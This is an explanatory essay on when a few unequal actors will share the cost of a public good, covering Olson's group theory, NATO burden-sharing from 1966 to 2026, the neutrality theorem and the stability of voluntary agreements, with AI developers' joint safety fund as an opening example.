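# When a few unequal powers will keep sharing the cost of a common good

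## The problem: a few unequal actors and a cost that benefits them all

Firms and governments sometimes share the cost of something that benefits them all, although no authority can make them do so. For example, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, four competing AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors put more than $10 million into a fund, opened in October 2023, for independent research on the safety of advanced AI. The Forum is a non-profit through which the developers work together on safety. By December 2025, a second group of eleven outside teams had received over $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from that month.

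Economists treat such cases as a public goods problem, which they have studied mostly through other examples: military alliances, climate treaties, the control of contagious diseases, and price cartels. An actor here is any firm or government that decides for itself what to pay and whether to take part. In many of these cases the actors are few and very unequal, and no higher authority can tax them. The question is under what conditions they will keep paying.

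The definition of a public good that best suits this problem comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965). A good is public for a group if, once any member consumes it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest. Olson deliberately ties the definition to a particular group. A parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private one for people who must buy a seat in the stands. A high price is a public good for all the firms in an industry, while their customers pay for it. What a few large actors jointly provide for themselves may therefore help, harm or make no difference to everybody else.

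Because nobody can exclude those who don't contribute from the common good, each actor would like the others to bear the cost. Free riding means benefiting from what others provide while contributing little or nothing. It doesn't require bad faith, and it can be hard to recognise from outside. For instance, Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum after its founding, and the Forum does not name them among the fund's donors. That alone does not make them free riders, since a firm can also contribute by doing safety research in its own laboratories.

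Actors who want to do better than this can form an agreement, in which the members choose their contributions so as to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A full agreement includes every actor. Since members can leave at will, economists ask whether the agreement is stable, and the usual test comes from work on price cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, called a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, apply the same test to public goods. Write π(i, S) for what actor i gets when the actors in group S have an agreement. The agreement is stable if

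- π(i, S) ≥ π(i, S without i) for every member i, and
- π(j, S) ≥ π(j, S with j) for every outsider j.

The right-hand side of the first condition is the member's exit payoff, which is what it would get by leaving while the other members carry on. A member that leaves saves most of its costs and, because the good is public, still benefits from whatever the others provide. A member may therefore be much better off under the agreement than without one, and still gain by leaving.

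### Why small numbers matter

Olson wrote mainly to explain why large groups fail to act on their shared interests. Each member of such a group wants the common good but has no interest in paying for it. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has been able to live on voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can call on. Small groups are different, and to explain why, Olson first compared what one member gains from the good with what the good costs. Suppose a common good is worth 100 to the whole group and costs 30. A member who receives more than 30 per cent of the benefit will gain by buying it alone, even if the others pay nothing. In general, the group is likely to get some of the good if one member's share of the benefit exceeds the ratio of total cost to total benefit.

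Olson called a group with at least one such member privileged. It may need no organisation. It can still fail to provide the good for a while if several members are willing to pay but each waits for another to go first, though Olson thought they were unlikely to all keep making that mistake.

In an intermediate group, no member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is paying. If one stops, the cost to the others rises visibly and they may stop as well. That member can foresee this and may therefore keep paying, but Olson regarded the outcome as indeterminate. He held only that such a group gets nothing without at least tacit coordination.

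A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. Members therefore have no reaction to fear if they stop contributing. Such a group needs coercion or what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or penalize individual members according to whether they have contributed.

Intermediate groups differ from latent ones in whether a member's withdrawal is noticeable, not in how many members they have. Olson defined noticeability by the information and institutions that a group actually has, so a group can make withdrawals noticeable by publishing each member's contribution. But five large firms that can each hide what they spend on safety may behave like a much larger group.

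Work on cartels leads to the same point. In the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, firms outside the cartel always earn more than firms inside it, because they enjoy the high price without restricting their output. This gives members a reason to leave, but with a finite number of identical firms some stable cartel always exists, because a member that leaves lowers the price that it receives too. If there are infinitely many firms and each is negligible, the price does not change when one leaves, and no cartel is stable.

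Olson's broader claim, that larger groups do less to further their common interests, does not always hold. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray modelled groups that compete for a prize by lobbying. They showed that if the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as a quadratic function, the larger group is more likely to win, even when its members must divide the prize. Each member of a large group does less, but small efforts have disproportionately low costs, so the group's total effort is greater.

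A simple example shows how the two views can both hold. Suppose each of n identical actors values a unit of a public good at 1, and providing q units costs an actor q²/2. Each actor, deciding alone, provides 1 unit, for a total of n. The best outcome for the group is n units from each, for a total of n². Three actors therefore supply 3 units when 9 would be best, and ten actors supply 10 when 100 would be best. The larger group produces more, as Esteban and Ray would expect, but it also falls further short of the best outcome, as Olson argued. The shortfall is the more relevant measure for actors trying to share a cost.

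### Four meanings of power

Talk of powerful firms or states runs together several advantages that affect an actor's behaviour quite differently.

An actor may have more at stake and therefore a high valuation, meaning that one more unit of the common good is worth a lot to it. This is close to what Olson meant by the "size" of a member. It is a doubtful advantage, because the largest member tends to carry a disproportionate part of the burden. In Olson's view, it also bargains from a weak position, because it can only threaten to provide less of the good, which would hurt it more than the small member it is trying to persuade.

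An actor may also be able to provide the good more cheaply than others. Finus and McGinty suggest that the cost of cutting emissions rises more slowly in countries that burn a lot of coal, such as the United States and China, than in Norway or France. In their model, an actor whose costs rise half as fast contributes twice as much when it decides alone, exactly as it would if it valued the good twice as much. But members of an agreement who maximise their joint payoff give most of the work to whoever can do it cheaply, regardless of who values the result most.

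Even a small actor can have a strong position outside the agreement. If an actor's payoff from leaving is high, the other members must offer it a great deal to stay. This is often true of an actor that places a low value on the common good, because it would have contributed little on its own and benefits from the others' contributions whether or not it signs.

Most people probably think first of excluding or punishing those who don't pay. A public good, by definition, rules out exclusion. If those who pay can keep the others out, they share a club good, and the incentives change. Punishment can still work through something other than the good itself, as with Olson's selective incentives, but somebody has to set it up and carry it out. Relaying a report by The Information, Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan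 a joint standards body modeled on the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. The body's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September.

### Three actors and two benchmarks

Take three actors, A, B and C, who value each unit of a public good at 6, 3 and 1. A contribution is the amount of the good that an actor provides at its own cost, and a contribution of q units costs its provider q²/2. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of a little more, is then q itself, so every further unit is dearer than the last. If Q is the sum of the three contributions, each actor's payoff is

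payoff = valuation × Q − q²/2.

This is Finus and McGinty's payoff function with simple numbers. The three actors face the same costs and differ only in how much they value the good. Each unit benefits all three in full, whoever provides it.

Suppose each actor decides alone. A gains 6 from every unit it adds, whatever B and C do, so it keeps adding until its marginal cost reaches 6, at q = 6. By the same reasoning, B stops at 3 and C at 1. The total is 10 units. A receives 6 × 10 = 60 in benefits at a cost of 6²/2 = 18, for a net benefit of 42. B's net benefit is 30 − 4.5 = 25.5 and C's is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the combined net benefit is 77.

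Now suppose they maximise their joint payoff. One more unit is worth 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 to the three together, so each should contribute until its marginal cost reaches 10. Each provides 10 units at a cost of 50, and the total rises to 30 units. Without side payments (money or other benefits that members pass to one another), A gets 180 − 50 = 130, B gets 90 − 50 = 40, and C gets 30 − 50 = −20, for a joint payoff of 150.

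| Actor | Valuation | Contribution alone | Payoff alone | Contribution in full agreement | Payoff in full agreement | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 42 | 10 | 130 | +88 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 25.5 | 10 | 40 | +14.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 10 | −20 | −29.5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 77 | 30 | 150 | +73 |

The three actors together gain 73 by cooperating. When A goes from 6 units to 10, the group's benefits rise by 40 and its costs by 32, a net gain of 8. B's move from 3 to 10 adds 24.5, and C's move from 1 to 10 adds 40.5. More than half of the total gain therefore depends on extra effort from C, the only actor that the agreement makes worse off.

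Inequality makes one of the three lose from cooperation here, but it has much less effect on their total gain. If the three had valued each unit equally, at 3⅓, they would still have provided 10 units acting alone and 30 together, and their total gain from cooperation would have been about 66.7 instead of 73. But each one's payoff would have risen from about 27.8 to 50, so none would have been better off acting alone.

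In Olson's terms, A, B and C are a privileged group, because A would provide its 6 units even if the others did nothing and would come out 18 ahead. The group will therefore get some of the good, but only a third of the amount that would serve it best. A start-up cost of 50, due before the first unit could exist, would change the classification. A would lose by paying it alone, because its gain before that cost would be only 42 even if B and C then added their usual 3 units and 1. The three would then be an intermediate group, in which no single actor would be willing to begin the project even though it was well worth having.

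Olson's doubts about the threats of large members apply fully here. If A stopped contributing its 6 units, A would lose 18 and C only 6. Even a joint threat by A and B to withdraw everything would not hold C to its 10 units. With no help, C would provide 1 unit for itself and end up with 0.5, which is poor but better than the −20 it would get by contributing 10. C therefore does better by refusing, as long as the only sanction is to withhold the good.

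A could compensate C instead. A gains 88 from full agreement, and 29.5 would cover C's loss compared with everyone acting alone. But if A and B would keep cooperating without C, C has no reason to accept that amount, because it would get more than 9.5 by leaving.

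## What each actor pays when there is no agreement

When A, B and C act alone, each contributes the same amount whatever the others do, because every unit of the good is worth as much to them as the one before. With most common goods, though, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The more defence a country already has, for instance, the less it will pay for another unit. Each actor's contribution then depends on the others', and the cost tends to fall on whoever wants the good most.

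Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked this out with NATO in mind. Many observers thought the United States bore too much of the alliance's cost, and the members kept failing to raise the forces they had themselves called necessary. The European members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, which was puzzling because they were closer to the front line and less able to defend themselves alone.

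Olson and Zeckhauser began by observing that an ally's defence spending works like a gift of income. If a country's allies supply defence that would have cost it 10, the country is as well off as if it had received 10 in cash and spent it on defence. It would normally rather spend part of that 10 on other things, so it cuts its own defence budget. A reaction curve shows how much defence a country will supply for each amount its allies supply. Where two countries' curves cross, their contributions are in equilibrium because neither wants to change its own.

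### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs but value defence differently. As an illustration, suppose that when the two have Q units of defence in total, one more unit is worth 18 − Q to Big Atlantis and half as much, 9 − Q/2, to Little Atlantis. Either country can buy a unit for 6.

Big Atlantis would buy 12 units on its own, and Little Atlantis would buy 6. If they became allies and kept buying the same amounts, they would have 18 units, and the last of these would be worth almost nothing to either. Both would therefore cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total reaches 12, but Little Atlantis has no reason to buy anything as long as the total is above 6. In equilibrium Little Atlantis buys nothing, and Big Atlantis pays for all 12 units but gets only two-thirds of the benefit.

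The exploitation hypothesis, as economists call it, is that actors who value the good highly pay more than their share of the benefits, while those who value it little pay less than theirs. The word "exploitation" is misleading if it suggests bad behaviour, because each country is doing what suits it best. For that reason, Olson and Zeckhauser thought moral appeals to the smaller allies were inappropriate and useless.

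Little Atlantis pays nothing only because the example ignores that Big Atlantis has less left for everything else as its defence bill grows. Including this effect weakens the result but doesn't remove it. Suppose that Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, with the same income per head and the same tastes, and that it supplies exactly twice as much defence. Both countries enjoy the same total, so another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, but it costs both the same. Either Big Atlantis will then want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, so proportional sharing breaks down.

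The exploitation hypothesis also holds for A, B and C, who don't react to one another. Acting alone, they contribute 6, 3 and 1 units, in proportion to their valuations, and each actor's cost rises with the square of its contribution. A therefore bears 18 of the total cost of 23, or 78 per cent, but receives 60 per cent of the benefits. C bears 2 per cent of the cost and receives 10 per cent of the benefits.

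The two Atlantises also have too little defence. With 12 units, another one would be worth 6 to Big Atlantis and 3 to Little Atlantis, or 9 in all, and would cost 6. They would do best with 14 units. As with A, B and C, this happens because each country compares the cost of a unit with its own benefit and ignores the other's.

Olson and Zeckhauser found one exception to disproportionate sharing, but none to the shortfall as long as the members would still like more of the good. The exception arises when a country spends all of any extra income on defence, so help from its allies doesn't lead it to cut back. They thought this might be roughly true in an all-out war. Between 1941 and 1944, Britain maintained or even increased its war effort while the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side.

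### The neutrality theorem

If contributions depend on income, it seems natural to expect that a transfer of money between the actors would change how much they provide together. Often it doesn't. Take two actors with incomes of 100 and 80, and let one unit of income buy one unit of the public good. Each actor's utility is its private consumption multiplied by the total amount of the public good, G. An actor can increase this product by contributing more as long as its private consumption is greater than G, so it stops when the two are equal. If the richer actor contributes a and the poorer one b, their reaction curves are

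- a = (100 − b)/2
- b = (80 − a)/2.

The curves cross at a = 40 and b = 20, so G is 60 and each actor has 60 left to consume.

If 10 of income moves from the richer actor to the poorer, both have 90 and each contributes 30. The total contribution is still 60, and each actor still consumes 60. The actor that lost 10 contributes 10 less, and the actor that gained 10 contributes 10 more. Their joint income of 180 has to cover two private consumptions and the public good, which are all equal in equilibrium, so each must be 60 however the actors divide the 180.

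Peter Warr published this result, the neutrality theorem, in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). It doesn't depend on this particular utility function. *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) shows that contributors with the same tastes and costs always end up with the same private consumption, and hence the same utility. The actor that began with 20 more than the other therefore finishes level with it. Both are worse off than they could be, since the best total for the pair would be 90.

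Neutrality holds only while both actors contribute. If the incomes were 130 and 50, the poorer actor would give nothing and the richer one would give 65, so greater inequality would slightly increase the total. Neutrality also fails if one actor can provide the good more cheaply than the other, because moving income to the cheaper provider then raises the total. Within those limits, a rich actor gains nothing by making an unconditional gift to a poorer one that already contributes. The recipient contributes more, but the donor contributes less by the same amount.

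### Why the small ally can hold out

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that when a large country and a small ally threaten each other over contributions, the small ally usually has the advantage. They argued, crediting Klaus Knorr of Princeton University with both points, that the large country is hurt most by withholding its own contribution, as Olson also held, and that it has less to win. Even if its hard bargaining succeeds, it gets only the small addition that a small country can make, whereas a small country that succeeds gets a large one.

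Suppose, for example, that Big Atlantis announces it will buy nothing, hoping that Little Atlantis will buy the 6 units it would want on its own. Even if this worked, Big Atlantis would still want 12 units in total and would gain by buying the missing 6 itself. Little Atlantis can foresee that Big Atlantis will buy units anyway, so it can wait.

Two features of alliances make such threats weaker still. First, the damage may be irreversible. If the United States had disarmed in the 1960s to push its allies to spend more, and the Soviet Union was as dangerous as American policy assumed, the United States might not have survived to enjoy the savings. Second, a firm may gladly drive a rival out of the market, but a country whose ally falls to a common enemy then faces a stronger enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser also noted that an alliance treaty typically binds its members to defend one another without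 specifying how they will share the cost. By signing, the larger powers give up their best bargaining weapon, the threat not to defend an ally that won't pay.

### The tests of 1966

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the exploitation hypothesis using 1964 figures for the 14 NATO members that had armed forces. If large countries value the alliance's defence more, they should spend a higher percentage of their national product on it. The two economists ranked the countries by gross national product and by the share of it spent on defence, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.49, which was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A separate set of figures for 1960 gave 0.635. Differences in income per head did not explain the result.

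With only 14 countries, one unusual case can change the correlation a lot. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence share, 7.7 per cent. Without Portugal, the same 1964 figures give a correlation of about 0.73. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had little to do with NATO's purposes.

The evidence from two other international ventures was weaker. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger members tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.404. For foreign aid, the correlation between national income and the share of it given as aid was 0.77 in one dataset and 0.439 in another, where it was not statistically significant. Olson and Zeckhauser left the question of aid open because they suspected that donors also had private reasons to give, since many concentrated their aid on their own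 past or present colonies.

### Paying a fixed share of every unit

One of the 1966 tests examined spending on NATO's common infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. Each member raised and paid for its own forces, but the members divided infrastructure costs by negotiated percentages. Under this arrangement, called marginal cost sharing, each member pays a fixed percentage of the cost of every additional unit. The correlation between national income and the percentage of income spent on infrastructure was −0.538, so larger countries tended to pay less in relation to their income. In 1960, according to the figures Olson and Zeckhauser used, the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined national income and accounted for 74 per cent of their military spending, but it paid only 37 per cent of the infrastructure costs. Norway accounted for 0.3 per cent of military spending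 and paid 2.2 per cent of infrastructure costs.

Marginal cost sharing changes the price each actor faces. A small ally that pays for its own forces bears the full cost of each unit, although most of the benefit goes to others. If it instead pays 10 per cent of a shared bill, it gets the whole unit for a tenth of the price, and it can't leave the purchase to others.

Suppose the two Atlantises keep the 12 units that Big Atlantis already buys but divide the cost of any extra units in proportion to their benefits. Big Atlantis then pays 4 per unit and Little Atlantis 2. Big Atlantis wants more units until 18 − Q = 4, and Little Atlantis until 9 − Q/2 = 2. Both conditions give Q = 14, which is the best total for the pair. For the two extra units, Big Atlantis pays 8 and receives benefits of 10, while Little Atlantis pays 4 and receives 5.

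If the cost of all 14 units were shared in the same way, Little Atlantis would refuse. It would have to pay 28 for an extra benefit of 5, since it already enjoys the first 12 units for free. Marginal cost sharing is therefore easiest to agree on for something new that nobody is yet providing alone.

Marginal cost sharing can explain why the large countries' excess burden would disappear, but not the negative correlation, which means that the small countries paid more in relation to their income. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that the small countries had other reasons to be generous. The facilities were all in continental Europe, where most of the countries were among the smaller members, and they eventually became the property of the host. Building them brought in foreign currency, and since the sums were small, a country could gain some prestige at little cost by offering to pay a larger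 percentage. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that the percentage sharing mattered more than these private gains, but a comparison of 14 countries can't separate the two effects.

The arrangement has lasted. NATO's common funds came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States produces about half of the alliance's GDP but paid about 14.9 per cent of that sum, under a formula that starts from members' national incomes. Members spend many times more on their own forces, though, and the 1966 problem remains there.

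### Size, valuation and private benefits

As Olson and Zeckhauser said, the exploitation hypothesis is strictly about how much each country values the common good, and national product was only a convenient stand-in for that. A country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a distant one of the same size, and they expected the border country to pay a larger share of the cost than it received of the benefits.

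In Buchholz and Sandler's model, actors may differ in income, in how strongly they prefer the public good to private consumption, or in productivity, meaning how much of the good they get for each unit of income spent. If actors differ in only one of these, the one with more of it contributes more. Each example below has three actors. The preference weight is the exponent on the public good in the utility function, so a higher number means a stronger preference.

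| What differs | Incomes | Preference weights | Productivities | Spending on the public good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 4/3 |
| Preference | 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1/5, 2/5 |
| Productivity | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/6, 4/9 |
| Income and preference, in opposite directions | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1/3, 1/6 | 1, 1, 1 | 2/5, 1/5, 0 |

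In the last row, the poorest actor pays the most and the richest pays nothing, the reverse of what Olson and Zeckhauser found in 1964. The same happens if the poorest actor is by far the most productive. Among contributors who are otherwise alike, those who can provide the good most cheaply end up worst off in this model, because they do more of the work for a good that all enjoy equally.

A strong preference may come from a private benefit that an actor gets only from its own contribution. Portugal's war in Angola and the rivalry between Greece and Turkey are examples. In 2000, Greece and Turkey spent 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of GDP on defence, while Britain spent 2.4 per cent and Germany 1.5. Such benefits reduce both the shortfall and the disproportion, because they give actors a reason to contribute that doesn't depend on the others. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded, oddly, that some mistrust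 between allies can be useful because it leads them to keep larger forces, though it also makes coordination harder.

Explaining a country's spending by its valuation of the good can be circular. If high spending is the only evidence that the country values the good highly, any level of spending would fit the explanation. A fair test needs evidence of the country's valuation other than its budget.

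### NATO spending in 2025 and 2026

NATO's recent figures provide such a test, because the threat from Russia has grown sharply and is much closer to some members than to others. The tables in NATO's annual report for 2025 no longer show the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found. The rank correlation between GDP and the share of GDP spent on defence works out at 0.23 for the 27 members with armed forces in 2014 and zero for the 31 in 2025.

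Newer estimates from July 2026 put four countries near Russia at the top. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, includes these estimates. Those for the largest economies are in a Reuters report carried by Știrile ProTV's *Lista extinsă a țărilor care ating obiectivele NATO pentru cheltuielile de apărare* (2026). The table lists some of the estimates beside the GDP and 2014 figures from NATO's annual report.

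| Member | GDP in 2025 (billion dollars) | Defence share of GDP, 2014 | Defence share of GDP, 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30,674 | 3.71% | 3.17% |
| Germany | 5,043 | 1.16% | 2.69% |
| United Kingdom | 4,020 | 2.13% | 2.56% |
| France | 3,367 | 1.82% | 2.22% |
| Italy | 2,549 | 1.13% | 2.1% |
| Poland | 1,032 | 1.86% | 4.68% |
| Greece | 283 | 2.24% | 3.65% |
| Lithuania | 95 | 0.88% | 5.33% |
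| Latvia | 48 | 0.97% | 4.92% |
| Estonia | 47 | 1.90% | 5.11% |

Only five countries already meet the target of 3.5 per cent for core defence spending that NATO members set themselves for 2035. Four of them border Russia (Lithuania and Poland through its exclave of Kaliningrad), and the fifth is Greece.

Distance from Russia therefore looks like a better guide than size, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2014 the five members that bordered Russia and the other 22 both spent an average of 1.4 per cent of GDP on defence. By 2025, after Finland had joined, the six bordering members averaged 3.6 per cent and the rest 2.3 per cent. Their distance from Russia had not changed, but being close to it seemed more dangerous after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. This supports the explanation that members spend according to how much they value defence, because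 the same countries, still small, began to spend much more once they had more to fear.

It also corrects a detail in Buchholz and Sandler, who had already cited the eastern members as countries with a strong preference for defence. They put Lithuania's defence share in 2014 at 2.7 per cent, using World Bank data, but NATO's figure was 0.88 per cent, among the lowest in the alliance. Most of the eastern members' high spending is more recent than this example suggests.

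A country that seems to value the common good highly may be paying partly for its own benefit. An air defence battery in Estonia helps deter an attack on the alliance, but it protects Estonians first. Spending figures don't separate what the Baltic states contribute to their allies' defence from what they spend to protect themselves. To the extent that they are protecting themselves, they bear a heavy burden without being exploited by their allies.

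Rens van Dam, of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, and Loek Groot calculated what European members would pay if each paid according to its valuation, which they estimated from its distance to Moscow. The Baltic states and Finland would pay the largest percentages of GDP, and Portugal, Iceland and Spain the smallest. Poland already spends nearly what the formula would require in 2035, while Germany falls furthest short in absolute terms. Van Dam and Groot are proposing fair shares rather than testing the theory, since they assume that valuation falls with distance.

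The largest member still does a disproportionate share of the spending. In 2025 the United States had 52 per cent of the members' combined GDP and accounted for 59 per cent of their defence spending. The gap was much wider in 2014, when it did 73 per cent of the spending with about half of the GDP. Its share of spending also overstates what it does for its allies because, as van Dam points out, American forces serve national aims all over the world.

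### The American threat to withdraw

The United States has meanwhile been making the kind of threat that Olson and Zeckhauser thought would not be believed. President Trump has hinted at leaving the alliance, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. In June 2026, according to CSIS, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that the country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other members met their spending targets. If Hegseth meant the common funds, the dues are less than a thousandth of what the United States spends on defence, so the forces matter far more.

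Olson and Zeckhauser doubted such threats because they assumed that the United States had a great deal to lose by carrying them out. The American government now says that Europeans should take primary responsibility for the conventional defence of their continent (Al-Monitor, 2026). If this is because it values European security less than it used to, the threat is more credible than it was in 1966, since the United States would believe it had less to lose by withdrawing.

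A credible threat can shift the burden, but it usually lowers the total contribution. In the example of the two actors with incomes of 100 and 80, if the richer one cuts its contribution from 40 to 20, the poorer one raises its own from 20 to 30. This makes up only half of the cut, so the total falls from 60 to 50.

In 2025, American defence spending fell by about $12 billion in constant prices, while that of the European members and Canada rose by about $94 billion. The usual kind of reaction curve cannot produce an increase eight times as large as the cut, so the allies must have come to value defence more, or have been preparing for a much larger American withdrawal, or both.

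The timing suggests that both fear of Russia and pressure from Washington raised spending. Spending by the European members and Canada (excluding Sweden, which joined that year) had already risen by about 16 per cent in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so fear of Russia is the more likely cause of that rise. Belgium, Canada, Portugal and Spain, all far from Russia, spent between 1.27 and 1.55 per cent of GDP that year. In 2025, by the estimates in NATO's annual report, all four reached exactly 2.00 per cent, the target NATO had set in 2014. Four governments deciding separately that they needed more defence would be very unlikely to arrive at the same round number. It looks much more like they were responding to pressure and chose the least that would satisfy Washington.

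Some of this response appeared only in estimates. In July 2026 NATO revised the 2025 spending figures for Albania, Slovenia and Czechia to 1.48, 1.57 and 1.86 per cent, after earlier estimates had put all three at 2 per cent or slightly above. Members are having the same difficulty with the newer and much higher target. ICDS's *NATO's New Defence Spending Target* (2026) found that most of the countries planning to reach it well before 2035 lie near Russia or on the Baltic Sea. Half of the members intend to reach it only by the deadline, and few of those have published a plan for paying for it.

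Spain obtained an exemption from the new target even though it has the seventh-largest economy in NATO. It could hold out because it is about as far from Russia as a European member can be, so it has less to fear than the others if the alliance spends too little.

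## Joining or leaving when no money changes hands

Spain could refuse NATO's new spending target and still belong to the alliance. But often an actor must either sign an agreement and do what the members decide, or stay out and do as it likes. Economists study this choice with a two-stage game taken from the cartel model of d'Aspremont and colleagues. In the first stage, all the actors decide simultaneously whether to join. In the second, the members choose the contributions that maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Members do not pay each other, just as the firms in the cartel model could not redistribute their profits.

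Economists solve the game backwards. They first work out what everyone would contribute under each possible membership, then test each membership for internal and external stability. Finus and McGinty point out that a stable agreement is a Nash equilibrium, in which no actor can gain by changing its own decision to join or stay out while the others keep to theirs.

### Why identical actors stop at three

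In the earlier example, n identical actors each value a unit of the good at 1 and pay q²/2 to provide q units. An outsider contributes 1 unit, as it would with no agreement. In an agreement of m members, another unit is worth m to the members together, so each member contributes m units.

A member that leaves cuts its own contribution from m to 1. This saves it (m² − 1)/2 in costs and loses it m − 1 in benefits, a net gain of (m − 1)²/2. But the other members no longer take its interests into account, so each of them contributes one unit less, which costs the leaver m − 1. It therefore stays if m − 1 is at least (m − 1)²/2, or

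2(m − 1) ≥ (m − 1)².

Without payments between members, an agreement holds together only if it has at most three members (m = 3). A member that leaves an agreement of three saves 2 and loses 2, and Finus and McGinty assume that an indifferent actor joins. A member that leaves an agreement of four saves 4.5 and loses 3. The limit is three whether there are four actors or two hundred, and it stays the same if the good becomes more valuable to everyone or cheaper for everyone to provide. A leaver's loss grows in proportion to the number of members it leaves behind, but its saving grows with the square of that number, because members of a large agreement have to contribute much more than outsiders.

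The limit depends on the shape of the benefits and costs. Ansink and Weikard (2023) note in *Agreeing on public goods or bads* that it falls to two if each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before. Outsiders then respond to an agreement by cutting their own contributions. In a worked example of a price cartel, d'Aspremont and colleagues found that the limit was again three for any industry with at least four firms.

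### Barrett's paradox

The limit does no harm when there are only three actors, but it severely reduces what larger groups can gain. The table shows the same model's results for groups of different sizes. The last column gives the share of the possible gain in joint payoff that an agreement of three achieves.

| Identical actors | Units with no agreement | Units with an agreement of three | Units with full agreement | Part of possible gain achieved |
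|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 12% |
| 20 | 20 | 26 | 400 | 3% |

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion about treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty may attract many members when there is little to gain from cooperating, but it attracts few when there is a lot to gain. Economists call this the paradox of cooperation. Barrett relied partly on simulations. Finus, Furini and Rohrer supplied a full analytical proof thirty years later, in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*.

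*Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad, 2011) describes a simpler model that makes the reason easier to see. Each unit an actor contributes costs it 1 and returns the same fraction of 1 to every actor in the group, including itself. Nobody contributes alone, because the fraction is less than 1. Members of an agreement contribute only if their fractions add up to more than 1. The stable agreement is the smallest one that meets this condition. If one member leaves it, the rest stop contributing, so nobody can leave and still benefit. A member could leave a larger agreement and still benefit, because the rest would keep contributing.

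With ten actors and a fraction of 0.6, two members are enough to make contributing worthwhile, so two contribute and eight free-ride, although each unit costs 1 and is worth 6 to the group. If the fraction is only 0.11, contributing is worthwhile only when all ten join. All ten do, but they achieve very little because each unit is worth just 1.1 to the group.

### Why A, B and C cannot hold together

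Three identical actors can sustain a full agreement, but A, B and C are not identical. For unequal actors, Finus and McGinty derived a condition that works in the same way. Let v(i) be member i's valuation, and let β(i) measure how steeply its costs rise, so that q units cost it β(i)q²/2. Member i stays if

2β(i) × (sum of 1/β over the other members) ≥ (sum of the other members' valuations ÷ v(i))².

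The right-hand side is large for a member that cares much less about the good than the others do, because the agreement makes that member contribute mainly for the others' benefit. The left-hand side is large if the others can provide the good much more cheaply than member i can, because they then provide most of it and cut back a lot if member i leaves. Actors outside the agreement don't appear in the condition.

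A, B and C have the same costs, so for a full agreement the left-hand side is 4, and each member must value the good at least half as much as the other two together. A meets this condition, with 6 against 4, but B, with 3 against 7, and C, with 1 against 9, do not. Three members with equal costs can all meet it only if they value the good equally, because each needs at least a third of their combined valuation. In a pair, the member with the lower valuation must value the good at least 71 per cent as much as the other does. No pair here meets that condition, since B values the good half as much as A does, and C a third as much as B.

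If C leaves the full agreement, A and B still maximise their joint payoff and contribute 9 units each. C contributes 1 unit, bringing the total to 19. C's payoff is then 19 − 0.5 = 18.5, compared with −20 if it stays.

| Members | Total units | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Who gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 42 | 25.5 | 9.5 | – |
| A and B | 19 | 73.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 | B (would get 25.5) |
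| A and C | 17 | 77.5 | 46.5 | −7.5 | C (would get 9.5) |
| B and C | 14 | 66 | 34 | 6 | C (would get 9.5) |
| A, B and C | 30 | 130 | 40 | −20 | B (would get 46.5) and C (would get 18.5) |

A would get only 66 by leaving the full agreement, so it wants to stay. But in every possible agreement, at least one member does better by leaving, so the three are left with the 10 units they provide separately.

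B and C have different reasons to leave. C loses by cooperating at all. B is better off with the full agreement than with none, and leaves only because it would gain even more if A and C carried on without it.

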